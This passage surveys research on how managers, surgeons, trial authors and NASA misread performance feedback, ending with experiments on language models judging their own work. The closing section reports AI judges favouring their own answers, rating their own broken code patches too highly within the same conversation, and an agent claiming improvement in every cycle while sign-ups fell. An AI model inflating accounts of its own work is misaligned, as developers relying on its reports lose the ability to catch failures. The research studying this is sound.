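Keil (2023), in *(In)consistent performance feedback and the locus of search*, reports that decision makers search less in unfamiliar technologies and outside the organization when performance is low on the primary goal and high on a secondary one. According to Tuck, Audia also found that poorly performing firms in the S&P 1500, an index of American companies, changed their resource allocation less if they were diversified and had "bright spots", meaning products or regions that were doing well. A bright spot can serve as an excuse for not changing, but it can also be a sound reason to leave part of a company alone.

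### Phone makers and conflicting standards

Even a single measure can look good against one aspiration level and bad against another. Joseph and Gaba (2015), in *The fog of feedback*, studied this problem among mobile phone makers, again using new products as the sign of a response. They compared each firm's results with its own past and with other firms' results, and examined how the two comparisons were related over time. They call the feedback consistent if the two rose and fell together, inconsistent if one tended to rise when the other fell, and ambiguous if they had little relation. Their use of "ambiguous" is narrower than usual, since inconsistent feedback can also be read in more than one way.

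Firms introduced more new products when two performance comparisons moved together (consistent feedback) or in opposite directions (inconsistent feedback), and fewer when the comparisons were nearly unrelated. A simple self-enhancement account does not easily explain the result for inconsistent feedback. One of two opposing comparisons will often provide an excuse, yet these firms responded more than those whose comparisons were nearly unrelated.

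A possible reason is that managers can still find a pattern in measures that contradict each other in a regular way. For example, if a phone maker beats its own past sales whenever the market booms but falls behind its rivals at the same time, its managers can work out that it is gaining less from the booms than others are. If the comparisons are unrelated, managers have no such pattern to act on. They may then do less because they flatter themselves or because they are confused, and researchers cannot tell which from a count of new products.

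### Information about a better or worse peer

Managers also compare themselves with colleagues. Denrell (2025), in *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations*, cites a study by Tarakci and colleagues in which middle managers' willingness to search for new strategic initiatives depended partly on how they performed relative to peers in their firm. Many companies now share performance data among staff in the hope that those who are behind will try something new.

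In *How Mixed Performance Feedback Shapes Exploration*, Lauenstein, Newark and Baumann (2025) ran an experiment in which they told some participants about a high-performing peer and others about a low-performing one. They measured how much participants explored, meaning how often they tried new options instead of repeating familiar ones. As the standard theory predicts, those told about the high performer explored more on average.

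The effect depended on how strongly people tended to self-enhance. Among people with a high-performing peer, strong self-enhancers explored less than the others, and about as little as people whose peer was doing badly. Lauenstein and colleagues attribute this to a change in the feedback. As participants learned the task, they began to beat their own earlier scores while still trailing the peer, so they could choose which comparison to believe. In *Providing performance information of peers as a management tool?*, an account from her university, KLU, Lauenstein says that self-enhancers focused on their own improvement even when they were doing poorly compared with others.

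A made-up example shows what this could mean for a whole organization. Suppose people without any information about peers explore in 40 per cent of their decisions. With a weak peer they explore in 30 per cent. With a strong peer, self-enhancers also explore in 30 per cent but everyone else in 50. If half the staff see a strong peer, half see a weak one, and h is the proportion of self-enhancers, the average percentage is

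0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × [30h + 50(1 − h)] = 40 − 10h

An organization without self-enhancers would explore as much as before, but different people would do the exploring. If half the staff were self-enhancers, exploration would fall to 35 per cent. This matches the direction of Lauenstein and colleagues' conclusion. Their data suggest that an organization that provides such information may explore as much as one that does not, or less, depending on its proportion of self-enhancers.

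An earlier conference paper from KLU, *Interpreting a Social Reference Point* (2021), reports that having a low-performing peer tended to reduce exploration when the task was less ambiguous, but not when it was more ambiguous. Ambiguity can therefore also weaken the effect of good news, by making it less clear that outperforming a colleague means much.

### Evidence that most people choose fair comparisons

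People who can choose their standard of comparison usually seek an accurate assessment rather than self-enhancement. In the first of two experiments by Audia and colleagues, participants chose which organizations to compare their own with, and they tended to choose similar ones that were performing better. According to IESE Insight's *To promote change, take off the rose-colored glasses*, participants played the chief executive of a waste company. When its results were poor, more of them chose weaker and less similar companies, though still only a minority. Those who did were also less likely to see a failure or to want a change of strategy.

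These participants did not have to report their evaluations to anyone, so they probably did not make their choices to impress an audience. They more likely misread their results than concealed them. The experiment also shows why an average can hide the problem. Most managers may judge their results fairly, while the few who don't are the ones with poor results, who most need to change.

Luger, in *Who depends on why*, examined the comparison firms that real companies chose over several years. After allowing for differences between industries, the study found that companies changed which firms they compared themselves with as their needs for comparison, such as self-assessment, changed. A change of comparison group is therefore not enough to show that a company is flattering itself.

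Public filings provide stronger signs of bias but weaker evidence that executives misread their results. Tuck describes a study in which Audia found that firms with powerful chief executives were more likely to use custom-made comparison groups in their filings with the American financial regulator, particularly when performance was low. Chief executives were paid more at firms that used these groups, and firms used them less when shareholders and analysts were watching closely. But an executive who knew that the firm had failed would have the same financial reason to choose a flattering group.

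People who hide a poor result from others may still learn from it. *The Upside of Sugarcoating* (2022), another conference paper from KLU, reports two experiments in which lower-level units could misreport their performance to a higher level. Units that did so explored more and tried riskier solutions.

### Can a mixed result justify waiting?

A manager with no self-image to protect may also have good reason to change less after a mixed result. Suppose she initially thinks that her strategy is equally likely to be working or failing. Her main measure is right 80 per cent of the time and her secondary measure 60 per cent, and their errors are independent. Change is expensive, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the strategy is failing exceeds 80 per cent. Bayes' rule gives these results:

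| Main measure | Secondary measure | Chance that the strategy is failing | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | 86% | Change |
| Bad | Good | 73% | Wait |
| Good | Bad | 27% | Wait |
| Good | Good | 14% | Wait |

The secondary measure affects the manager's decision only when the main one is bad, which is the pattern that Audia and Brion attribute to self-enhancement. She always gives it the same weight, but she is close enough to the threshold for change for it to matter only after a bad main result. Audia and Brion's unbiased manager also uses fixed weights, but they assume that a secondary measure will affect her willingness to change equally in every case. That may not hold if change is worthwhile only above some level of certainty.

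This explanation fits the disk-drive results well, since the companies that missed on both measures launched the most new products. It fits the radio experiment less well, because students could choose any amount of change from 0 to 100 per cent. Audia and Brion could have tested it by asking other students to advise a station that somebody else managed. If the advisers had responded to the same figures in the same way, self-image would not have been needed to explain the result.

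The differences between people are harder to explain as justified waiting. Lauenstein and colleagues found that strong self-enhancers with a high-performing peer explored less than others, although they had the same kind of information. But the researchers did not assign self-enhancement, and people who think well of themselves may have more confidence in their methods for other reasons.

The second experiment by Audia and colleagues provides the best evidence for a motive, because the experimenters induced it themselves. They used a leading questionnaire and an exercise to encourage self-enhancement, and according to IESE Insight this made participants more likely to ignore evidence that their strategy needed to change. Having good reason to wait cannot explain this effect. However, the participants were choosing which companies to use for comparison, so the experiment does not show how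 much of the response to conflicting measures is caused by self-enhancement.

Managers who argue over measures may also disagree about what their organization is for. *The Plural of Goal* (Levinthal and Rerup, 2021) lists three responses to conflicting outcomes: self-enhancement, political contests over interpretation, and accepting the ambiguity and using it to learn. An executive who stresses profits after a year of slow growth may be arguing for a different strategy. Fixing the order of goals in advance, as Audia advises, would at least make that disagreement explicit.

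Chambers, Alves and Aceves (2025), in *Learning from Inconsistent Performance Feedback*, used more than ten years of records from an online community and a laboratory experiment to study people whose evaluators disagreed about the quality of their work. As in earlier research, people changed their strategies less after inconsistent feedback. But they also put more effort into finding out which strategies worked, which partly explained their better performance later. Judged only by how much they changed their strategies, these people would have appeared not to learn.

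How far this applies to companies depends on whether managers can get clarification. A member of an online community may be able to ask an evaluator to explain a poor rating. A disk-drive maker with falling growth and rising profits would have to investigate its markets, run a trial or wait for another year's figures. Audia and Brion's data do not cover whether the companies did any of these things.

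## Field records and case histories

The disk-drive makers could argue about whether growth or profit mattered more, but the store managers Huffman and colleagues studied got clearer feedback. Every quarter, their employer sent them a table ranking all of them from best to worst. Many still expected to do better than their records suggested, and many remembered doing better than they had.

### Store managers who misremember their rank

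Each manager ran one store in a food and beverage chain. The firm ranked the managers on sales growth, a mystery shopper's rating, a regional manager's assessment, and profit against a target that allowed for the store's location. A better rank brought a larger bonus, and the median bonus was about 22 per cent of base salary. After each quarter, they discussed the results with their superiors.

In late 2015, 239 managers in the study predicted which fifth of the ranking they would finish in that quarter, and a correct guess earned about $22. They also tried to recall their second-quarter rank, which they had learned about two months earlier, and an answer within ten places earned $1.50. They could not look up the answer on their phones, and the researchers promised not to show their answers to the firm.

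A third of the managers predicted that they would finish in the top fifth. Overall, 47 per cent guessed too high and 17 per cent too low. This did not prove overconfidence, because the managers might have reasoned correctly from information that the researchers lacked. Huffman and colleagues therefore used the firm's records to work out each manager's most likely result from the previous eight quarters. Of the 77 managers for whom they could do this, 48 per cent had predicted a better result than their record suggested, and 21 per cent a worse one. Experience did not seem to help. Managers with less than two years in the job predicted the correct fifth 36 per cent of the time, and the others 35 per cent.

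The managers also remembered their ranks too favourably. Of all the managers, 56 per cent recalled a rank more than ten places better than the true one, and 24 per cent recalled one more than ten places worse. The average error was more than 30 places in the manager's favour. The best performers remembered their ranks quite accurately. Managers at the bottom could hardly have recalled a rank worse than their true one, but the bias was just as clear in the middle of the ranking.

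Managers with a flattering memory were about 20 percentage points more likely to be overconfident, judged by the eight-quarter prediction, though that estimate comes from only 75 people and has a standard error of 10 points. Huffman and colleagues also modelled how a manager with a perfect memory would predict. Compared with this model, 45 per cent of managers were too optimistic and 26 per cent too pessimistic. When the model used distorted memories instead, the figures were 24 and 23 per cent, so excess optimism was almost no more common than excess pessimism. The second model had an advantage because the researchers gave each manager whichever type of memory best fitted that manager's prediction, but it still fitted the data better than the first when they gave everyone the worst-fitting type.

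These records show that overconfidence can persist for years in a job with regular, clear feedback. The managers probably understood their rank when they received it, as Zimmermann's participants did, and later forgot or misremembered it. The payments and the confidentiality make concealment unlikely.

It is less certain that managers misremember because they want to flatter themselves. A manager who has forgotten her rank and thinks well of herself will guess a good one, even if she has no wish to deceive herself. Such guesses would be about right for the best managers and too high for the rest, which is what the researchers found. The researchers still favour the explanation that managers want to flatter themselves. In support of this, managers remembered a bonus based on the whole area's performance more accurately, and with less bias in their own favour, than results that reflected on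 them personally. The Conversation's *Why are investors so cocky?* describes a similar link between rosy memories and overconfidence among people who trade shares.

It's also unclear how much harm the managers' error did. In the following two quarters, the overconfident managers ranked no worse overall than the others. They tended to have higher profits but poorer customer service. Nobody tested whether managers would have predicted better while looking at their old rankings.

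### Surgeons and the deaths of patients

Surgeons can hardly mistake a patient's death for a success, but they may misjudge its cause. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino (2013) studied 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts who were using a fairly new form of bypass surgery, in which the heart keeps beating. Their data covered 6,516 operations between 1999 and 2009. They counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards, which happened in about 3 per cent of cases.

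They then estimated how a surgeon's earlier successes and failures, and those of colleagues at the same hospital, related to the next patient's risk of dying. They adjusted for the patient's age and illnesses, for lasting differences between surgeons and hospitals, and for improvements over time. The changes in the table come from these estimates.

| One more earlier operation in which | Change in the odds that the next patient dies |
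|---|---|
| the surgeon's own patient died | +19% |
| the surgeon's own patient survived | −0.7% |
| a colleague's patient died | −3.5% |

By these figures, about 24 successes offset one death. At a death rate of 3 per cent, a surgeon has about 32 successes for each death, so surgeons still improved with practice overall. The result for colleagues' failures was weaker than the other two and narrowly missed statistical significance.

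KC and colleagues explain the pattern by how people assign blame. Surgeons may blame their own failures on bad luck or a very sick patient, and so see nothing to correct. When a colleague fails, they may blame something the colleague did and try to avoid it. Heidhues and colleagues describe a learner who makes a similar mistake by blaming circumstances for a shortfall.

The records don't show what the surgeons thought, and KC and colleagues say their design cannot identify the cause. A surgeon whose skill was declining, or whose patients were becoming sicker in ways the records missed, would also have deaths followed by more deaths. The researchers did check the recorded risks and found no sign that surgeons with more past failures operated on more dangerous cases.

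Blaming luck may also have been correct in many cases. The average surgeon in the study did about 92 of these operations and would have lost fewer than three patients at the average death rate. One more or one fewer death could easily be chance, so a surgeon could learn little from the count alone. A detailed review of each death might have taught them more, but the study has no information on what the surgeons reviewed or discussed.

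Lee and Park (2024), in *Giving up learning from failures?*, followed 307 Californian surgeons who performed bypass operations in 133 hospitals between 2003 and 2018. Surgeons improved as their own failures accumulated, up to a point, and then got worse. According to Davis, in *Tepper School Study Finds Not All Failures Lead to Learning*, the decline began later among surgeons with elite training or certified expertise. Lee and Park suggest that each failure offers something to learn but that repeated failures wear down the motivation to learn it, though they didn't measure motivation directly.

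Studies of whole organizations also conflict. KC and colleagues cite research on orbital launches, where organizations learned more from failure, and on railways, where they learned more from success. They speculate that the difference depends on who stays in the organization. If it dismisses the manager of a failed launch, the people who remain are learning from someone else's failure, which the surgeons also seemed able to do.

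### "Spin" in reports of medical trials

Researchers who test a treatment usually name one main measure of success, the primary outcome. By convention, they call a difference statistically significant if there would be less than a 5 per cent chance of one at least as large if the treatment had no effect. When the difference in the primary outcome is not significant, they have to decide how to describe a trial that has not shown what they hoped.

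In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), Isabelle Boutron and colleagues examined 616 reports of trials published in December 2006 and found 72 with a clearly identified primary outcome that was not statistically significant. Two readers went through each of the 72 reports with a standard form, looking for "spin", which meant any way of reporting, whatever the motive, that stressed a benefit despite the result or drew attention away from it.

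| Part of the report | Reports with spin |
|---|---|
| Title | 18% |
| Abstract, results | 38% |
| Abstract, conclusions | 58% |
| Main text, results | 29% |
| Main text, discussion | 43% |
| Main text, conclusions | 50% |

Spin was most common where authors had the most freedom to interpret. In 17 of the 72 reports, the abstract's conclusions dealt only with the treatment's effectiveness.

In *Do infographics 'spin' the findings of health and medical research?*, Muller, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) used much the same definition for 119 trials published between 2018 and 2020. They list common forms of spin, such as stressing a secondary outcome or a subgroup that did well, or describing two treatments as equally effective because the trial found no significant difference between them. A chief executive who cites whichever ranking looks best does something similar. Muller and colleagues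 found spin in the conclusions of 24 per cent of abstracts, compared with Boutron's 58 per cent.

That looks like a large improvement, but the two samples differ. Muller and colleagues took trials only from leading journals that published graphical summaries, and 91 per cent of these trials were preregistered. Boutron's sample covered journals of all kinds. Recent studies of single fields are less encouraging. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology* (Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues, 2025) found spin in 35 of 66 abstracts (53 per cent), close to the old figure. *The reporting quality and spin of randomized controlled trials of endometriosis pain* found that spin became more intense overall between 2010 and 2023 but declined in journals with more citations. Only 21 of its trials had nonsignificant results, so the trend is uncertain. Spin may have become rarer in leading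 journals but not much rarer elsewhere.

Because the definition leaves out motive, none of these figures separates authors who misread their results from authors who understood them and wanted a more attractive paper. Commercial pressure is an obvious possible motive. *Evaluation of spin in abstracts of papers in psychiatry and psychology journals* (2019) found no link between industry funding and spin, but only 12 of its trials had such funding, and its margin of error is wide enough that their odds of spin could be anywhere from a third to three times those of other trials. Even a precise finding of no link would not rule out other incentives, since academics without commercial funding also benefit from publishing positive results.

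Spin in a trial's abstract can mislead readers, whether or not the authors believed it. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes an experiment in which Boutron's team randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read abstracts of cancer trials with or without spin. Those who read the spun versions rated the treatment as more beneficial. A doctor can therefore draw the wrong conclusion about a drug from a trial report without ever having treated anyone with it.

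A nonsignificant result does not prove that a treatment failed. If a trial puts the benefit at 5 points, with a plausible range from −1 to 11, the treatment may well work. Authors who call it useless are also misreading the evidence, and *Reporting and interpretation of results from clinical trials* found this error to be common. In 54 per cent of 120 nonsignificant treatment comparisons, authors concluded that the treatment had no benefit. Only 3 of the 94 trials mentioned uncertainty in their conclusions. Trial reports therefore contain errors in both directions, and a count of spin alone includes only those that favour the treatment.

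### Near misses

KC and colleagues could classify every operation by whether the patient lived, but they had no record of which patients nearly died. Such near misses are easy to count as successes because the patient survived.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) reports experiments on how people judge near-misses. Some of the participants worked at NASA. Participants read about the manager of an unmanned space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed, although only luck separated the near-miss from the failure. In another task, participants decided whether to keep driving a rover on Mars through bad weather. Those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms were more willing to take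 the risk, even though everyone had the same information about the odds.

People are right to treat a safe outcome as some evidence of safety, but they mistakenly ignore how it came about. Suppose engineers think a seal is equally likely to be sound or unsound. A sound seal is damaged on 5 per cent of flights, and the damage destroys the craft one time in 100. For an unsound seal, the figures are 30 per cent and one time in 10. A craft now returns safely with a damaged seal.

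Engineers who record only the safe return should lower the probability that the seal is unsound from 50 to 49 per cent. Engineers who also record the damage from the same flight should raise it to 85 per cent, because the probability of a safe return with damage is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 if the seal is unsound and 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 if it is sound.

KC and colleagues cite research by Kim and Miner in which firms did learn from the near-failures of other firms. Like the surgeons, firms may find it easier to accept a lesson from someone else's mistake.

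### How damage to Challenger's seals became acceptable

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings should have sealed that joint. Engineers had been finding damage to these rings on recovered boosters for more than four years.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traces how NASA and Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, came to accept damage to the rings that sealed the booster joints. The original design assumed that hot gas would not reach the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. Tests indicated that a ring would still seal with considerably deeper erosion, and there was a second ring behind the first, so the engineers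 concluded that the damage was an acceptable risk.

That conclusion became the standard for judging later flights. When erosion appeared again in 1984, engineers compared it with the amount they had already accepted instead of the original expectation of none. In January 1985, after the coldest launch yet, they found that gas had blown past the first ring in one joint. That April, the first ring in another joint failed altogether and gas damaged the second. NASA then formally restricted launches because of the joint, but waived the restriction for each flight that followed.

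Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. In her account, the engineers and managers mostly followed the rules, taking each new problem through formal reviews and producing a technical argument for flying. The warnings were also hard to interpret, because damaged flights alternated with undamaged ones and a small amount of erosion came to look routine. In terms of aspiration levels, the standard for success kept loosening to include the latest result.

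In one of these arguments, officials cited a safety factor of three because erosion had gone only a third of the way through a ring. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that a safety factor means spare strength in a part that is working as designed. The designers had expected no erosion, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

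The records also contained a warning about cold. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued that cold might stop the rings from sealing, but the flights with ring damage that they discussed had taken place in both cold and warm weather. The commission later added the flights without damage. All four launches below 65 °F had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. Somebody could therefore have found the pattern before the launch, but the commission already knew that cold mattered, which made it easier to choose the right comparison.

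The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that Vaughan's account attributes to culture what was an exercise of power. On his view, some people recognized the danger, but others had the authority to ignore them. Six months before the launch, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a failure of the joint could cost lives. Thiokol's engineers later recommended against launching below 53 °F. NASA managers objected strongly, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. One senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

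Each account explains a different part of the events. Normalization explains well how engineers who did not want to take risks could accept erosion between 1981 and 1984. It explains the final evening less well, because by then the people who knew the joint best were openly objecting. It is impossible to tell from the documents what the managers privately believed. Vaughan thinks they sincerely judged the risk acceptable, while Perrow stresses the pressure to launch. They could both be right, since a manager under pressure to launch may come to believe that launching is safe.

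The case also cannot show how often normalization leads to disaster. Historians studied the O-rings because *Challenger* was lost. Engineers accept unexpected wear in many machines, often after good tests, and historians seldom study the organizations that were right to do so. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up after insulating foam struck its wing, and investigators found that NASA had grown used to foam strikes in much the same way. This makes it more likely that the pattern persisted at NASA, but investigators chose this case, too, because it ended badly.

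Historians also know how events turned out, so they are susceptible to the hindsight bias that Fischhoff measured. A memo that warned of disaster stands out in the archive more than the many warnings that came to nothing. To limit this bias, Vaughan tried to reconstruct each decision from what people knew at the time, but her readers still know that seven people died.

### *When Prophecy Fails* and its reappraisal

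For decades, the most famous case of people refusing to accept a failure was that of a small religious group near Chicago. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, said that beings from another planet had told her a flood would destroy much of the country on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue believers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter had observers secretly join the group, and published their account as *When Prophecy Fails* in 1956.

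According to the book, neither the saucers nor the flood came, and after some hours of distress Martin announced a new message saying that God had called off the disaster because the group's faith had spread so much light. Members who had avoided publicity then began telephoning newspapers and seeking converts. Of the 11 who had faced the failure together, only two gave up their belief completely. Most believers who had spent the night elsewhere, without the group's support, drifted away. Festinger and colleagues used the case to support the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people are uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions, and try to reduce the conflict.

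In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly (not the philosopher) compared the book with newly opened papers from its authors' archives. He concluded that its central claims were false and that the authors knew it. By his account, the group sought converts before the prophecy failed, then soon stopped and broke up. Martin herself recanted. Kelly also found that the observers had interfered heavily with the group, for example by inventing psychic messages. Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted he had helped bring about the events of the decisive night.

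Martin, however, later led another religious group under the name Sister Thedra and went on reporting messages from space beings until her death in 1992. She may have given up the flood prophecy but kept the beliefs that produced it. That still differs from the book's claim that a failed prediction made a whole group more eager to win converts.

The theory of cognitive dissonance could still be right without this case, because experiments on it do not depend on Martin's group. But the book is no longer good evidence that believers respond to a clear failure by recruiting. Even if every detail had been accurate, the observers were helping to run the group, so they could not have shown what its members would have done without them.

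The authors had formed their theory before the date of the flood and were looking for a group that would persist. They may have seen a few telephone calls to newspapers and sincerely taken them for the burst of recruiting they expected. If so, they misread their results. Kelly's reappraisal draws a harsher conclusion from the archive, that they knew the group had collapsed and concealed the failure of their own prediction.

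## Controlled experiments on language models judging their own work

An experimenter can show a language model the same piece of work in a hundred independent conversations and change only who seems to have written it or how much the model can see. Historical cases like the *Challenger* launch don't allow this kind of comparison, because nobody can rerun the evening before the launch with different managers in the room.

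### Measuring self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than independent measures of their quality justify. In the usual test, a language model judge is given two answers to the same question, one of them its own, and picks the one it rates higher. Picking its own answer most of the time does not prove bias, because a strong model's answers should usually be better than a weak model's.

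To tell bias from merit, researchers need an independent verdict on each pair, such as the answer key to a mathematics problem. Suppose the judge's own answer is better in 80 of 100 pairs but the judge picks it in 88, an overall bias of 8 points. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split such a figure into two kinds of error. If the judge picks its own answer in 76 of the 80 pairs where it is better, and in 12 of the 20 where it is worse, then

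bias = 0.20 × 0.60 − 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.08

The first product measures credit that the judge's answers received without earning it, and the second measures credit that they earned but did not receive. Because the two can offset each other, a small overall bias can hide a serious problem. This judge prefers its own answer in 60 per cent of the cases where that answer is worse, which is the figure that matters to a developer who relies on the judge to catch mistakes.

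In the best-known early study, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models compare summaries of news articles. GPT-4 could recognize its own summaries, and the better a model was at recognizing its own text, the more it favoured that text. Wataoka and colleagues proposed a simpler cause the same year, according to *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026). They proposed that models acting as judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, which includes their own. A model could show either effect without wanting to look good. Roytburg and colleagues point out that the earliest tests did not check whether the answers models favoured were better.

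### Correcting for quality and for difficulty

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to separate a judge's bias from the quality of the answers. In their simplest illustration, a judge's rating is 0.8 times the human score, plus 0.25 if the answer is the judge's own. When people score both answers at 0.5, the judge gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40. But if people score the judge's answer at 0.3 and the other at 0.6, the judge rates them 0.49 and 0.48, and no one could detect the bias without the human scores.

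The full statistical model also accounts for how lenient each judge is in general, which criterion it is applying, and whether the answer comes from a model in the same family. It was fitted to 5,364 answers that nine models gave to 596 prompts. Three trained people rated each answer on six criteria, such as helpfulness and completeness. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own families.

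The biases were small, but good models also had similar scores. The self-bias was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the difference between the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it could change which of them ranked higher. However, the method depends on the human ratings, so a real difference in quality that the judge notices but people overlook can look like bias.

Even perfect human ratings would leave another innocent explanation. A model that cannot solve an equation may also be unable to recognize a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by taking the questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, and replacing the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model. If the judge picks the substitute just as often, its mistakes have nothing to do with authorship. They repeated four earlier lines of research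 with this control, using 16 mostly older models. A few of their results show how much it matters:

| Judge and task | How often it picks its own worse answer | Excess over its rate for another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54% | +20 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 31% | −5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65% | +23 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49% | −18 points |

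Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 per cent of the self-preference that the older methods measured exceeded the control. About half of the experiments still showed a statistically significant effect, and the larger models tended to show more of it. In a repeat of the 2024 experiment on summaries, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries less than it favoured other models' inferior summaries. This result depends on the accuracy of GPT-5's judgements, which determined which summaries counted as inferior.

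The substitutes were imperfect matches, since two answers can both lose to a rival and still differ in quality. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, or only models of similar ability. Asking judges to reason step by step before voting did not reliably reduce the remaining bias, and Qwen models sometimes became more biased.

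The control changes the explanation for the errors but not their frequency. Qwen2.5 72B still preferred its own wrong solution to a correct one 54 per cent of the time. A developer who has a model check its own work will miss failures whether the model favours its own answers or cannot recognize a wrong one.

### Models that seem to underrate themselves

Some recent models seem to rate their own work too low. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the payments company Visa, five models explained which kinds of shop carry a high risk of fraud and disputed payments. Each model then scored all five sets of explanations, including its own, on a ten-point scale. Twenty-six people in the payments industry scored the same explanations without knowing which model had written them.

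| Model | Its score for itself, compared with other models' scores for it | Its score for itself, compared with the experts' scores for it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.33 | −0.01 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.31 | +0.20 |
| Perplexity Sonar | +0.21 | +0.79 |
| Grok 4 | +0.71 | +1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.77 | +1.14 |

GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet look self-critical only when compared with other models, which gave almost every model generous scores. On average, the model judges scored explanations 0.46 points higher than the experts did. Comparing judges with their peers also has to make some look harsh, because their deviations from the average for any one set of explanations add up to zero. Compared with the human experts, GPT-5.1 scored itself accurately and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored itself slightly too high.

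Hiding the models' names shrank the deviations from peers by about a quarter on average and reversed none of them, so the names were not the main cause. But each model wrote only one set of explanations, so a quirk in that set could account for much of the model's deviation, however many times the judges scored the explanations. Llama 3 8B is a better example of a model that underrates itself, because Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared its ratings with human ratings of hundreds of answers, though the effect was largest on one criterion, whether an answer stayed faithful to its source material.

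### Judging work in the conversation that produced it

The judge in these studies sees a finished text, but a working agent often has to assess its work in the same conversation where it did it, as when a programmer asks it to fix a bug and then asks whether the fix is correct. Khullar and colleagues tested whether this affects the model's judgment. They use the term self-attribution bias for a model's tendency to rate an action more favorably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

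The experiments covered ten models. The tests of code correctness used SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, and included only faults that a weaker model had failed to fix. Each model read the description of a fault and the relevant files, wrote a patch (a change to the code) and rated how correct the patch was. The software project's own tests determined whether the patch worked. The model gave its rating in one of three settings: in a new conversation, with the patch in the user's message; in a later reply, with the patch shown as the model's own earlier message; or in the same reply in which it wrote the patch.

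A useful judge gives working patches higher ratings than broken ones. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Where the model rates its patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
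| Later reply in the same conversation | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| Same reply as the patch | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

These figures appear to describe GPT-5 rating its own patches, not an average of the ten models. Ratings rose most for the broken patches. If every rating had risen by the same amount, the order of the patches and the AUROC would not have changed, and a developer could have corrected the problem by requiring a higher score to accept a patch. Because broken patches gained more than working ones, raising the required score can't fully restore the separation between them.

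The patch and the description of the fault were the same in every setting, so missing information cannot explain the drop. A lack of skill cannot explain it either, because the model separated good patches from bad ones almost perfectly in a new conversation. By the test that separates unclear feedback from misreading, the failure was visible and the model either misread it or reported it wrongly, but a rating alone is not enough to tell which.

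Telling a model who wrote the work made little difference to its ratings. In a separate test with other patches, the researchers used new conversations and told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. Its average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. This counts against the idea that models protect something like a reputation, because a person with that motive should respond to hearing that the work is theirs. But the models may have given the statement little weight.

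The bias was strongest when the judge had written the patch itself. Ratings usually rose much less when the experimenters placed another model's patch in the conversation as if the judge had written it. Claude Sonnet 4 still reached an AUROC of 0.99 when judging GPT-5's patches this way. A developer who tests a judge on ready-made examples could therefore wrongly conclude that it judges its own output reliably.

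Khullar and colleagues used short tasks with a single patch to judge. They do not know how large the effect would be in a long task, where an agent makes hundreds of decisions and may no longer see the early ones.

### The sign-up page experiment

The models that judged patches could see the evidence. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, studied work whose success depends on events that the judge cannot see. They asked an agent to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up. The agent could change the landing page, the sign-up steps and the marketing text.

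A program simulated the visitors and calculated the number of sign-ups from four features of the site: whether it had a clear button to click, the size of the page, the number of steps a visitor had to complete, and the length of the text. The agent did not know this formula. Park and Choi ran the program on a separate network and checked before every run that the agent could not reach it.

Each run had six cycles. In each cycle the agent proposed a change, and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. Accepted changes stayed on the site and rejected ones were undone. The experiment compared three evaluators:

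- The agent's own claim that the change was an improvement.
- A stronger model that read the full text of the site, the exact changes and its own past verdicts. Its instructions told it to demand evidence, to reject by default and to beware of decorative additions that make a page heavier.
- The simulated sign-ups themselves, with a rule to accept a change only if they rose.

The experiment had three runs with each evaluator, or 54 cycles in all. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but sign-ups fell or stayed the same in 56 per cent of them.

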